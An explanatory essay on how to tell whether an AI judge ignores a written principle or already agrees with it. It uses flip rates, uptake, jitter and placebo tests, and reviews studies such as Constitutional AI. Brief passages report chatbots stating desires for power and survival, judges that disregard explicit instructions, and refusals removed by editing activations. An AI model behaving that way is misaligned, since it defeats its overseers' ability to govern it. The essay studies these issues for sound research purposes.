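# How to tell whether an AI judge ignores a written principle or already agrees with it

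## What does it mean for an AI judge to apply a written principle?

An AI judge is a language model that reads one or more answers, usually from another language model, and returns a verdict, such as which of two is better. Developers use AI judges when they need more verdicts than they can afford to collect from people, whether to compare two versions of a product or to train a new model. The judge often also receives a *principle*, a written instruction that tells it what to prefer or forbid. A list of principles is a *constitution*. Some studies instead use the terms rubric, criterion or policy, but the difference matters little here.

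Written principles are appealing because people can read them, and can argue over and amend them in a way nobody can with a hundred thousand separate ratings. This assumes that the text affects the judge's verdicts. The natural check is to add, remove or alter a principle and count how many verdicts change. Sometimes hardly any do, and the count alone doesn't show whether the judge ignored the principle or already agreed with it.

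### One judging call

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that the dog next door barks all night and that he has complained twice, and asks how to make his neighbour do something about it. The chatbot produces two answers. Answer A is four paragraphs long and suggests keeping a diary of the noise, writing to the neighbour, going to the local council and trying a mediator. Answer B is two sentences long and recommends waiting by the neighbour's car one evening with a baseball bat.

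A program then assembles a prompt for the judge containing the man's message, a principle, the two answers labeled A and B, and a closing phrase that cues the judge to name one of them. In this example, the principle is "choose the answer less likely to help someone commit violence". The judge returns only the label A.

The judge returned A, as the principle requires, but the principle may not have affected the verdict. It is one line in a prompt of several hundred words, and the judge very probably already tends, from its training, to mark down answers that recommend assault. So "applying a principle" can mean two things. In a weak sense, the verdict only conforms to the principle, meaning that a careful person who read the principle and the two answers would have picked the same one. In a stronger sense, the verdict depends on the principle, so that if the principle had required B, the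 judge would have returned B. One call is enough to establish conformity, but establishing dependence takes at least two calls with different prompts. People usually mean dependence when they say that a constitution governs a model.

### How verdicts become training labels

The best-known example is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. In the first stage, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a principle, and the researchers train a model on the rewrites. The second stage adds a judge, which they call the *feedback model* because its verdicts are used in training.

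In the second stage, the assistant produces two answers to a message designed to draw out harmful behaviour. The feedback model then receives the conversation, one principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and the two answers as options. The researchers read off the probability that the model assigns to each option, rather than having it write out a verdict, and rescale the two probabilities to add up to one. If the model gives 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B (invented figures), with the rest spread over other continuations, the label is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

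Bai and colleagues produced 182,831 labels of this kind, combined them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and trained a *preference model* on both. A preference model scores a single answer, and training moves its scores towards agreement with the labels. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to produce answers with higher scores.

The preference model scores answers without reading any constitution, so a principle can influence this stage only through the labels. A principle that changes no labels has no effect here. But because the labels are probabilities, a principle can lower a label from 0.9 to 0.6 while the verdict stays at A, and a count of changed verdicts will miss this. Such changes may matter, since the team found that graded labels worked much better than labels of plain 0 or 1.

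It is hard to say how much the text mattered in 2022. Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles in the rewriting stage and saw no significant effect on harmlessness scores. But this result applies only to rewriting, and it concerns the size of the list more than its content. Many of the 16 principles are very similar (several amount to "choose the less harmful response"), so a longer list may not add anything new. The team also rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers and had the impression that behaviour improved, but they gave no figures.

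### Constitutions in current use

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier list of standalone principles with a long constitution that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. The company says that it uses this constitution at various stages of training, and that Claude uses it to produce training data, including "rankings of possible responses". Those rankings now serve the purpose of the earlier judging call, but the announcement does not describe the prompts used to produce them.

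Some of the other data in that list exists to help Claude learn and understand the constitution. The feedback model of 2022, by contrast, was typically a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but had received no further training in how to behave. A judge that has already trained on a constitution retains some of its content, so deleting the text from the prompt does not remove all of its influence. Such a judge would probably react less to the written principle, even if the document as a whole has shaped it a great deal.

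OpenAI has a comparable document called the Model Spec. In March 2026 OpenAI presented it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, and said that it wants its models to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and the applicable instructions from the company, developers and users. OpenAI also reports rates of compliance with the Spec of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. A model could reach a high rate because the Spec shaped it, or because ordinary training for helpfulness and safety leads to much the same behaviour, and the rate doesn't distinguish between these causes.

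### When the public writes the principles

Whether an AI judge's verdicts depend on the written principle matters more when outsiders were asked to write it. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, who proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 passed moderation, and cast 38,252 votes.

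The researchers chose among the statements using a score called group-aware consensus. They sorted the voters by voting pattern, which produced two opinion groups. For each statement, they estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree, then multiplied the two probabilities. A statement accepted by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. The team merged duplicates and reworded the remaining statements as instructions, most of which begin "Choose the response that". The resulting public constitution had 75 principles and shared roughly half of its concepts with Anthropic's own list.

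Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters found them similarly helpful and harmless. But the model with the public constitution had lower scores for social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, so changing the constitution did have some effect. We can't tell from this design which principles produced it, and the researchers say they had no direct measure of whether a model adheres to its constitution. They also gave both models the same set of harmful prompts during training, and suggest that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have been better. That seems right, since a principle about accessibility for disabled people gives a judge little basis for choosing between answers that all concern burglary.

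Another reason to expect weak effects from a constitution of this kind is that a selection rule that rewards agreement across groups favours statements almost nobody disputes, and a model trained to be helpful and harmless probably follows many of those already. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide who largely agreed with the existing Model Spec. OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. In related work, OpenAI had participants rate criteria for answers on a scale from "avoid this" to "do this" and add criteria of their own. Participants who do this work can fairly expect to know whether what they wrote has any effect.

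### A running example

Two example principles are enough for most purposes. The violence principle, taken from the judging call, is "choose the answer less likely to help someone commit violence". The brevity principle is "choose the shorter answer". The public constitution contains similar principles, one against condoning violent behaviour and another in favour of clear and concise answers. Suppose that the judge, without instructions, avoids answers that plainly help with violence and otherwise tends to choose the fuller answer, though not every judge will prefer fuller answers.

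The *default* is the verdict a judge gives on a case when the prompt contains no principle. The prompt still has to ask something, normally just which answer is better, so a default is never entirely free of instructions. A case is an *agreement case* if the principle requires the same verdict as the default, and a *divergence case* if it requires a different one. Here are four invented cases, each with a long answer and a short one.

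| Request | Long answer | Short answer | Default | Violence principle | Brevity principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a neighbour's dog barking | How to file a noise complaint | Threaten him with a bat | Long | Long (agreement) | Short (divergence) |
| Boil an egg | Timings, altitude, peeling | "Ten minutes" | Long | No verdict | Short (divergence) |
| Hurt a former colleague | A worked-out plan | A refusal and an offer to talk | Short | Short (agreement) | Short (agreement) |
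| Write a petrol-bomb scene for a thriller | A scene with a usable recipe | A scene without the recipe | Long | Short (divergence) | Short (divergence) |

The barking dog is an agreement case for the violence principle and a divergence case for the brevity principle, although the request and the answers are the same. The label therefore depends on the principle and the judge as well as the case. If a more cautious judge marked down the recipe in the thriller without being told to, the last row would become an agreement case for both principles. The egg is neither kind of case for the violence principle, because that principle doesn't apply to it. If a researcher leaves many such cases in a test set, the principle will seem to have no effect simply because it doesn't apply to them.

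The *flip rate* is the share of cases whose verdict differs between two versions of the prompt:

flip rate = (cases with a different verdict) ÷ (all cases)

The two versions might be a prompt with the principle and one without it, or two prompts with different principles. Everything else has to stay fixed, including the order of the two answers. If a researcher runs the same 100 comparisons with and without the violence principle, and 5 verdicts change, the flip rate is 5%. The flip rate counts all changed verdicts equally, whether they move towards what the principle requires or away from it.

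*Jitter* is the share of verdicts that change when the researcher runs the identical prompt again. It arises because programs commonly draw a model's words at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns to them, so a close comparison can come out as A on one run and B on the next. Verdicts can vary more when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because the words of the reasoning are also drawn at random. Researchers can remove this source of variation by reading the probabilities of the two options directly, as Bai and colleagues did for their basic method. When they tested judges that reasoned first, they drew five samples for each question and averaged the resulting probabilities, which also made the judgments slightly more accurate.

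A flip rate means little until someone measures how often verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated. If 4 verdicts in 100 change on an exact repeat, then 5 changes after adding a principle are about what adding a blank line would produce, because with 100 cases, chance alone moves a figure of this size by around 2 points either way. If exact repeats always agree, the added text caused the 5 changes, though 5 is still a small number.

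A *low-sensitivity result* is a finding that the verdicts hardly change when the researcher adds, removes or alters a principle. In the running example, 95 of 100 verdicts stay the same. The researcher could get that figure with the violence principle, which this judge mostly follows unprompted, or with the brevity principle, which it mostly does not.

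## Why can the same low score mean either agreement or neglect?

A judge that keeps 95 of its 100 verdicts after receiving a principle may have already agreed with it on nearly every case, or may have disagreed on many cases and mostly ignored it. Some algebra shows why we can't distinguish these possibilities from the count alone. For one judge, one principle and one set of cases, let D be the share of divergence cases in the set. Let U be the *uptake*, the share of those cases on which the judge follows the principle once it is in the prompt.

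Adding the principle should change nothing on an agreement case, or on a case that it doesn't cover. Only a divergence case can produce a change, and only if the judge follows the principle. Jitter aside, then:

flip rate = D × U

Suppose a researcher tests the violence principle on 100 comparisons. In 95 of them, the judge already picks the answer that the principle requires. In the other 5, which resemble the petrol-bomb scene, the judge picks the answer with the recipe by default but switches every time when the principle is in the prompt. D is 0.05, U is 1, and the flip rate is 5%. This is *redundancy*, meaning that the judge's default already matches the principle in nearly every case.

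The researcher then tests the brevity principle on 100 other comparisons. The judge's default is the longer answer in 50 of them, so D is 0.5. With the principle in the prompt, the judge switches to the shorter answer in only 5 of those 50, so U is 0.1 and the flip rate is again 5%. This is *neglect*, because the judge usually keeps its default when the principle requires a different verdict.

| In 100 comparisons | Violence principle | Brevity principle |
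|---|---|---|
| Verdicts against the principle, before adding it | 5 | 50 |
| Verdicts that change | 5 | 5 |
| Verdicts against the principle, after adding it | 0 | 45 |

Whoever wrote the brevity principle would want to know about those 45 verdicts, and the flip rate contains no trace of them.

### What a flip rate does pin down

Many other pairs also multiply to 5%, such as D = 0.1 with U = 0.5, or D = 0.25 with U = 0.2, so the product alone isn't enough to determine D and U. Running ten thousand comparisons instead of a hundred would measure the product more precisely, but it still wouldn't show which pair produced it.

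The flip rate is the product of D and U, and neither can exceed 1, so each must be at least as large as the flip rate. If adding a principle changes 60% of verdicts, then at least 60% of the cases were divergence cases, and the judge followed the principle on at least 60% of those. A high score is therefore informative. A score of 5% only places each factor between 5% and 100%, and a score of zero means that either there were no divergence cases or the judge followed the principle on none of them.

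All this assumes that the principle leaves agreement cases alone, which real judges needn't do. A line about violence might make a judge suspicious of a perfectly innocent answer about kitchen knives. If a share e of the remaining cases flips for reasons of this sort, the formula becomes

flip rate = D × U + (1 − D) × e

With D = 0.05, U = 0.4 and e = 0.03, the result is 0.02 + 0.0285, or just under 5%. More than half of those changes would be mistakes. A score of about 5% can therefore also come from a judge that follows the principle less than half the time and occasionally makes mistakes because of it elsewhere.

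### One judge can do both

In the example, the same judge already agrees with the principle on violence and neglects the one on brevity. A researcher who pools the two tests gets 10 changed verdicts in 200 comparisons, again 5%, and might conclude that the judge doesn't respond to principles or that it already agrees with them. Each conclusion fits only half of the data. The problem is worse with a long constitution, because a single average over 75 principles could hide almost any mixture of agreement and neglect.

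The mixture can also occur within one principle. For example, the violence principle might have 12 divergence cases. In 4, the judge was nearly undecided, and the principle changes its verdict in all 4. In the other 8, the judge strongly favoured the forbidden answer, and the principle changes its verdict in only 1. Overall uptake is 5 in 12, or about 42%. But a researcher who happened to collect only close calls would have reported 100%, and one who collected only strong preferences about 13%.

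D depends even more directly on the choice of cases and judge, as the boiled egg and the thriller scene showed. It therefore makes little sense to call a principle "redundant" or "neglected" without specifying the judge and the set of cases.

The same rubric edit can bring one judge closer to human graders and move another further away, so a result from one judge may not hold for another. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B grade the same essays with the same rubrics, before and after adding context and three sample essays to the rubrics. They measured agreement with human graders by a rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the essays in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For one set of essays marked on word choice, the edit raised GPT-4o's agreement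 from 0.452 to 0.554 and lowered Llama's from 0.547 to 0.507.

### When either cause would have been enough

If two people drop lit matches on a dry haystack at the same moment, it would have burned down with only one of the matches, but it would be odd to conclude that the other did nothing. Philosophers call it *overdetermination* when an outcome has two causes and each would have been sufficient alone.

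The barking dog case has this structure because the judge's default and the violence principle both favour the noise complaint. Deleting the principle doesn't change the verdict, so the flip test gives a score of zero. But the principle may have had no influence on the computation that produced the verdict, or it may have had enough to settle the verdict even in a judge with no view of its own about violence.

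Redundancy means only that supplying the principle doesn't change the verdict. The judge may or may not have used the principle to reach it. This is why uptake counts only divergence cases. If a test set contains none, U is undefined, not zero, and repeatedly deleting and restoring the principle on that set won't reveal it.

One way around this is to remove the other possible source of the behaviour. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) describes an attempt at this with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers wanted to know what a set of written rules contributed when a model criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests. The models had already learned to refuse many such requests, so good behaviour could have come from the rules or from that earlier training. The researchers therefore suppressed the refusals before applying the rules,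 by removing a single direction from the models' internal activations.

In the terms used here, they weakened the default and so turned agreement cases into divergence cases. Their experiment tested rewriting, not judging, and intervening on a model's internals can have side effects, which the researchers checked for with separate benchmarks. The same reasoning still applies to judges. A principle that seems to have no effect when a judge has a strong default may have a substantial effect once that default is gone, as could happen when a developer switches to a more permissive judge.

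### Four levels of instruction

The best-known low-sensitivity result for AI judges comes from *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025), which examined whether judges follow their instructions or just prefer text similar to their training data. The study compared four ways of getting a score from a model, using eight public datasets in which people had scored writing on a total of 34 criteria, from fluency to logical correctness.

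The lowest level has no instructions. It uses *perplexity*, which is lower when a language model finds each successive word of a text more probable. At the next level, a generic prompt asks the judge to rate quality from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The third level adds only the name of the criterion, such as "Logicality". The highest level supplies the full rubric, which defines the criterion and describes each score. In the rubric for logicality in stories, a score of 1 means that the story is full of absurd things.

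The team then computed the correlation between each model's scores and the human ones, averaged over the criteria:

| Judge | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |
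| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |

Naming the criterion raised the scores of five of the six judges by 0.04 to 0.05. Adding a full rubric then raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by only 0.001 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 0.003, and it lowered Phi-3's. It substantially improved only the two small models with the lowest scores. On criteria about the quality of the text itself, perplexity scored 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompting.

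Murugadoss and colleagues explain the GPT-4 result by saying that the model's prior knowledge about evaluation already agrees closely with human judgement, so a detailed rubric adds little. That may well be right, but their figures are also consistent with other explanations.

A correlation of 0.469 accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the human scores. The rubrics came from the human raters' guidelines, so the human scores are a fair stand-in for what each rubric requires. If GPT-4's unprompted scores matched those requirements, as redundancy in the strict sense implies, the correlation ought to be much higher. The rubric seems to have had a lot of room to improve the correlation and didn't, which looks more like a large D with a small U. But human raters disagree with each other, especially about things like empathy, and no judge can correlate well with noisy scores. Some judges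 also can't detect the problem that the rubric covers. On logical correctness, GPT-4 reached 0.68 and Llama 3 70B only 0.34, and every model except GPT-4 gave high marks to wrong solutions.

Correlation with human scores doesn't measure how often a judge's verdicts change, as a flip rate does. If the full rubric led a judge to take one point off every answer, every score would change but the correlation would stay the same. Improvements on some items can also cancel out damage on others, leaving the correlation unchanged. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found something similar with ten newer reasoning models in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* When the judges marked answers to questions as right or wrong, the design of the judging set-up rarely affected their accuracy, but detailed prompts reduced their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, a change that accuracy alone would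 not have revealed.

The perplexity comparison shows that a score computed without instructions can agree with people about as well as a prompted judge does, at least on text quality. But this doesn't show that the judge is doing the same thing as the perplexity score, since two measures can each correlate at 0.45 with human ratings and correlate only weakly with each other. The correlation between the perplexity scores and the judge's scores would be better evidence.

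Averages also hide differences between criteria here. For fluency, the correlation barely changes across the three prompted levels (0.310, 0.314 and 0.312). For harmlessness, it climbs from 0.486 to 0.749 to 0.928, so the rubric's wording apparently mattered a great deal. Perplexity scored 1.000 on the same criterion. The team suggests this reflects how strongly fine-tuning discourages harmful text, but near-duplicate examples or a very small sample are at least as likely to explain a correlation of exactly 1. Story datasets with unusual criteria also gained steadily from more instruction, as we would expect if a judge's defaults cover ordinary criteria and it needs the rubric for unusual ones.

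The existing human ratings are enough to decide the GPT-4 case. D can be estimated from how often the judge's score under the generic prompt differed from the human raters' score. U can be estimated from how often the full rubric moved the judge to the human score on those items, and compared with how often a second human rater agreed with the first. If the scores rarely differed and the rubric often moved the judge when they did, the rubric would be redundant. If the scores often differed and the rubric rarely moved the judge, even though the humans agreed with one another, the judge would have neglected the rubric or been unable to apply it. A rubric that contradicts the judge's usual opinion would be an even harder test, which Murugadoss and colleagues left to future work.

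### Later studies with and without criteria

Other researchers have since taken criteria out of judging prompts, with mixed results. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a 2025 critique of AI judging, leans towards neglect. It cites findings that judges often rely on their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and that they conflate separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance. A judge that gives much the same score whatever quality the prompt names would also show small gains from better instructions, so the flat rows in the Microsoft table fit neglect about as well as they fit redundancy.

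Other experiments found that criteria matter. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), removing the criteria lowered the correlation with human ratings for both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, more than removing a reference answer did. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of AI writing, found a larger drop when it tested whether a judge ranked pairs of texts in the same order as human scores. With the full prompt, the judge agreed with people on 88% to 92% of pairs, depending on the writing task. Without the rubric, agreement fell to 72% to 78%.

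If we treat the human ranking as the verdict the rubric requires, these figures give a rough estimate of uptake. On the task of writing a whole piece, the judge without the rubric disagreed with people on 28% of pairs, so D is about 0.28. Adding the rubric raised agreement from 72% to 92%, a net gain of 20 points, so the rubric corrected at least 20 of every 28 wrong verdicts and U is at least 0.71. The same calculation gives minimums of 0.62 for editing, 0.50 for filling gaps and 0.45 for expanding a text. These are minimums because, if the rubric also made some correct verdicts wrong, it must have corrected more wrong ones than the net gain shows. The human scores are only a proxy for the rubric. Still, the judge had a fair number of verdicts to change and changed about half or more of them, so it neither already agreed with the rubric nor ignored it.

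The study that bears most directly on the Microsoft result is *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Oxford and Cohere. They point out that the Microsoft result can't show whether judges follow instructions or their training, because most instructions agree with what models learn in training. They asked 13 judges to label user requests as safe or unsafe, first with a safety definition in the prompt and then without one. Accuracy differed by no more than 0.02. On its own, this low-sensitivity result is as ambiguous as Microsoft's.

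They then changed the definition. People had labelled each request by topic and severity, so the team could work out the correct answer under any definition. One variant made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even a question about where to find help. On a set of 779 requests in four languages, the variants should have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%.

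Even if every one of those changes was correct, uptake was no more than about a third. This estimate is a little rough because the 15% counts how many correct answers changed, not how many of the judges' defaults were wrong under the new definition. But it is clearly closer to neglect than to redundancy. The judges had not simply failed to understand the definitions. When the team presented the same variants as a sorting task with categories 1 and 2 and no mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most of them also had no trouble applying an absurd definition under which only ball sports were unsafe.

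Alloula and colleagues conclude that their original definition broadly matches what the judges had already learned, which makes it redundant, and that the judges resist definitions that don't match. On this reading, the same 13 judges already agree with one principle and largely neglect two others. I would be more cautious about the claim of agreement, because the judges' accuracy under the original definition, averaged over safe and unsafe requests, was only about 67%, and supplying the definition didn't help. Some of the errors must come from the difficulty of the requests, which the team had chosen to be confusing or to depend on local knowledge. Others could come from neglect that a comparison of overall accuracy doesn't reveal.

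### What "best for humanity" leaves to the judge

A different ambiguity arises when a principle is so general that the judge has to supply most of its content. In Anthropic's classic experiment, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) wanted to discourage five tendencies in what chatbots say about themselves, including a stated desire for power and a stated desire for survival. They wrote four principles for each tendency. Under one, for example, the judge chooses the response that "indicates less of a desire for power and control". They also wrote nine general principles about what is best for humanity. Under one of these, the judge chooses the response that someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer.

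The judge was a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters and no further training. For the cleanest comparison, the team gave it the same questions and pairs of answers under each set of principles, and trained a separate preference model on each resulting set of labels. They tested how often each preference model scored a harmless answer above a risky one. The general principles did nearly as well as the specific ones on some traits and somewhat worse on average. They did worst on questions about an AI's sense of its own identity, where their preference model scored the harmless answer higher nearly 60% of the time (chance would be 50%).

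The judge could have filled in the content of "best for humanity" from its own values or from its knowledge of other people's. It might by default favour answers that express no wish for power, in which case the general principle was redundant, and the specific ones probably were too. Or it might have had no such preference but have learned from human writing what a lover of humanity would choose. In that case the principle affected the verdict by determining which part of the model's knowledge governed it. A pretrained model can presumably complete the sentence about the lover of humanity without any standing preference for humanity's good, just as a novelist can write a convincing miser without being one.

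The nine general principles also aren't as empty as the phrase suggests. Under one, the judge picks the response showing that an AI's preferences put the good of humanity over its own interests. Under another, it picks the response that is less existentially risky for the human race. A judge needs little interpretation to mark down an AI that wants power under either principle. The general principles did worst on personal identity, which none of them addresses. This contrast suggests that the text had some influence. If the judge had ignored both sets of principles, the labels would have been the same apart from random variation, and the trained models should have been the same too.

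Where the two sets of principles did equally well, we learn less from the comparison. The judge may have followed both, since both require the same answer, or it may have followed neither and given its default answer. The team could have distinguished these possibilities by having the same judge label the same pairs with no principle in the prompt. If those labels had matched the others, both sets of principles were redundant. If they had been much worse, the phrase "best for humanity" was improving the labels, and the model was filling in the details from its own knowledge.

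Even that run would need some care, because each prompt began with a few worked examples of the labelling task. If the answers in those examples favoured harmless responses, the judge could have learned that preference from them without any principle. Its choice would again be overdetermined, since the examples and the principle would each be enough to produce it. A thorough test would also run the judge with and without the examples, and would include a short principle that requires the opposite choice.

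The researchers varied the size of the preference model that learned from the labels, but used the same judge to produce the labels throughout. The general principles seemed to work only when the preference model had 175 billion parameters, which shows that small models had trouble learning these labels. The result doesn't show whether a small judge could have produced them, so it isn't evidence that a judge must be large enough to have absorbed human values.

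Kundu and colleagues call it a potentially huge problem that the AI system is left to interpret the principle, and they expect its interpretation to depend on culture, language and the mix of text in pretraining. Recent work on other principles gives an idea of how much the judge can contribute. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) extracted lists of principles from records of human choices and tried to predict further choices from them. A language model given the whole list was right 64.5% of the time. A majority vote, counting how many principles favoured each answer, was right 60.7% of the time, and the two methods agreed on only about 73% of cases. The researchers attribute part of the language model's accuracy to its own background preferences, which it can use to resolve conflicts and fill gaps in the list.

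A default can also be a rule for combining principles. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, gave judges the exact results of comparing two answers on five criteria and told them to name no winner when the criteria favored different answers. They explicitly forbade deciding by majority. Six models without step-by-step reasoning handled all the clear cases correctly, but named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. When the researchers swapped the positions of the two answers, the models chose the same answer again in 577 cases, and it was always the one that won on more criteria. Models that reasoned first broke the instructions in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. The errors count as neglect because the correct verdict was known and the default went against it. If the instructions had allowed a majority rule, the same choices would have looked like obedience.

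For "best for humanity", it would help to give judges from different developers the same principle and the same answers. Clifford and colleagues did this with their extracted principles. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a case, they agreed about which answer it favoured around 73% of the time, while one model repeating the task agreed with itself about 81% of the time. Part of the disagreement between models is therefore random variation between runs, and the rest comes from models reading the same words differently.

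## How do you build a test that separates the two?

A test that separates redundancy from neglect has to measure D and U separately. D is the share of cases where the judge's verdict without the principle differs from the one the principle requires, and U is how often the judge follows the principle in those cases when given it. The researcher therefore needs to know both verdicts for each case and needs enough cases where they conflict.

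People who maintain instructions for coding agents face the same problem. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied *skills*, packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular job. As models improve, they can do without some skills, and one published rule deletes a skill if the agent scores about the same with and without it. But an agent that fails both times also scores the same. In the team's library, 82 skills had full marks in both conditions and 18 had zero in both, so the rule would have deleted all 100. They prove that no measure that is zero whenever the two scores are equal can tell these groups apart, and that repeating the runs doesn't remove the error. They solve this by looking at the score without the skill. For a judge, this means comparing its default verdict with the one the principle requires.

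### Recording the default

The researcher first runs every case without the principle, keeping everything else the same, to record the judge's default verdicts. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) define a judge as a model together with its prompt template, rubric, decoding settings, serving system and the program that reads its verdicts. They treat a change to any of these as creating a new judge, so default verdicts recorded with one template may not hold for another.

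Each case needs more than one run, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same material. This can happen even when the judge's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it draws its words, is set to zero, as many developers do to make verdicts repeat. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times over the same material at temperature zero and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed from run to run, depending on the judge. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was about 5% overall, but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdicts differed between runs at all. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

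Jitter, the disagreement between a judge's scores on identical runs, varies so much that researchers have to measure it for the judge they are testing. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests whether reversing the numbers on a rating scale changes a judge's scores. The researchers measured how much the judge disagreed with itself on a second, identical run, and attributed only the disagreement beyond that amount to the reversal.

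Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. Five runs in each order of the answers would make ten per case. The order matters because a judge may choose by position. Usami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. It named a winner every time, but in 58 of the 60 pairs it chose the same position in both orders, so the winning answer changed when the order did. A judge like this can give the same verdict every time it sees the answers in the same order and still have no preference between them. A reasonable rule is that a case has a default only if the same answer wins at least 8 of the 10 runs. A judge that always picks the first position gives each answer 5 wins, so the rule excludes those cases.

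A *null test* shows the judge the same answer twice, so any preference cannot come from the answers. A judge that is allowed to declare a tie should do so. Usami and colleagues call a preference between identical answers *dark current*, after the current that a light sensor produces in darkness. In their main study, two judges, each tested under two sets of instructions, showed no such preferences in 102 trials, which puts the true rate below about 2.9% with 95% confidence.

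A judge can pass a null test without being able to pick the better answer. Under the stricter instructions, one of these judges chose the better answer in only 120 of 204 comparisons and declared 67 ties. A judge that always declared a tie would pass every null test without following any principle. If the judge has to name A or B, as in the running example, a test with identical answers measures how strongly it favours one position.

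### An irrelevant principle as a placebo

Adding a principle also makes the prompt longer, which can change verdicts by itself. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put meaningless made-up words in front of test questions. Average accuracy usually hardly changed, but accuracy on individual questions did. On one science test, Mistral Large 3 lost 3 points on average and 53 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, while other questions became easier for it. Even ten tokens of nonsense (a token is a word or part of one) had some effect. The questions affected in one model were almost unrelated to those affected in another, so a researcher can't apply a correction measured on one judge to a different judge.

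Those models were answering questions, but judges have the same weakness. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that irrelevant labels on the two answers shifted the verdicts of most judges tested, although one judging method almost eliminated the shift.

The test therefore needs a placebo arm, in which the judge receives an irrelevant principle of similar length and form. For the violence principle, this could be "choose the answer less likely to misstate the rules of chess", since none of the cases involves chess. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a blander placebo of about the right length. For most tasks, it is only a reminder to consider both groups and give a clear, properly formatted choice.

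A placebo can be more relevant than it looks. "Choose the more responsible answer" would be a poor placebo for the violence principle, because a judge could reasonably apply it to the baseball bat. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) reports a similar problem with background texts. The irrelevant texts still contained some of the right names, because the same general terms recurred throughout the collection.

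A placebo can also produce correct verdicts by accident. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge looked for errors in answers with the help of a source text. When the researchers substituted the source for a different item, the judge flagged more text, and some of the extra flags happened to fall on real errors. The researcher should subtract accidental successes of this kind:

net uptake = (share of required verdicts with the principle) − (share of required verdicts with the placebo)

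Both shares refer to the same divergence cases. If the judge gives the required verdict on 30% of them with the violence principle and on 12% with the chess principle, net uptake is 18 percentage points. Comparing the runs without any principle with the placebo runs also shows how much any added sentence changes this judge's verdicts.

### Editing the answers instead of the prompt

A judge's default preference can match a principle by coincidence. In the barking dog case, the judge may prefer the noise complaint answer because it is longer, without penalizing the other answer for the bat. A *response-side probe* checks for this by changing an answer to fit the principle better, without showing the judge the principle.

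Marx (2025), in *Constitutional sensitivities of LLM reward models*, tried this on two reward models (another name for preference models). Marx took 200 answers that people had rejected in a public harmlessness dataset and had GPT-4o mini criticise and rewrite each one according to a principle. The principles came from the public survey behind *Collective Constitutional AI*, ten from each of the two opinion groups. The simplest measure of sensitivity was the average difference in reward between the rewrites and the originals. The rewrites generally received higher rewards, and both models were most sensitive to the principles that an AI should have good qualities and that it should tell the truth.

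Marx warns that GPT-4o mini was itself trained to write answers that people like. Its rewrites may score higher for their tidy formatting, whichever principle it was applying. Marx also rescaled the results so that each model's sensitivities added up to one. This ranks the principles, but a model that barely reacted to any of them could produce the same ranking as one that reacted strongly.

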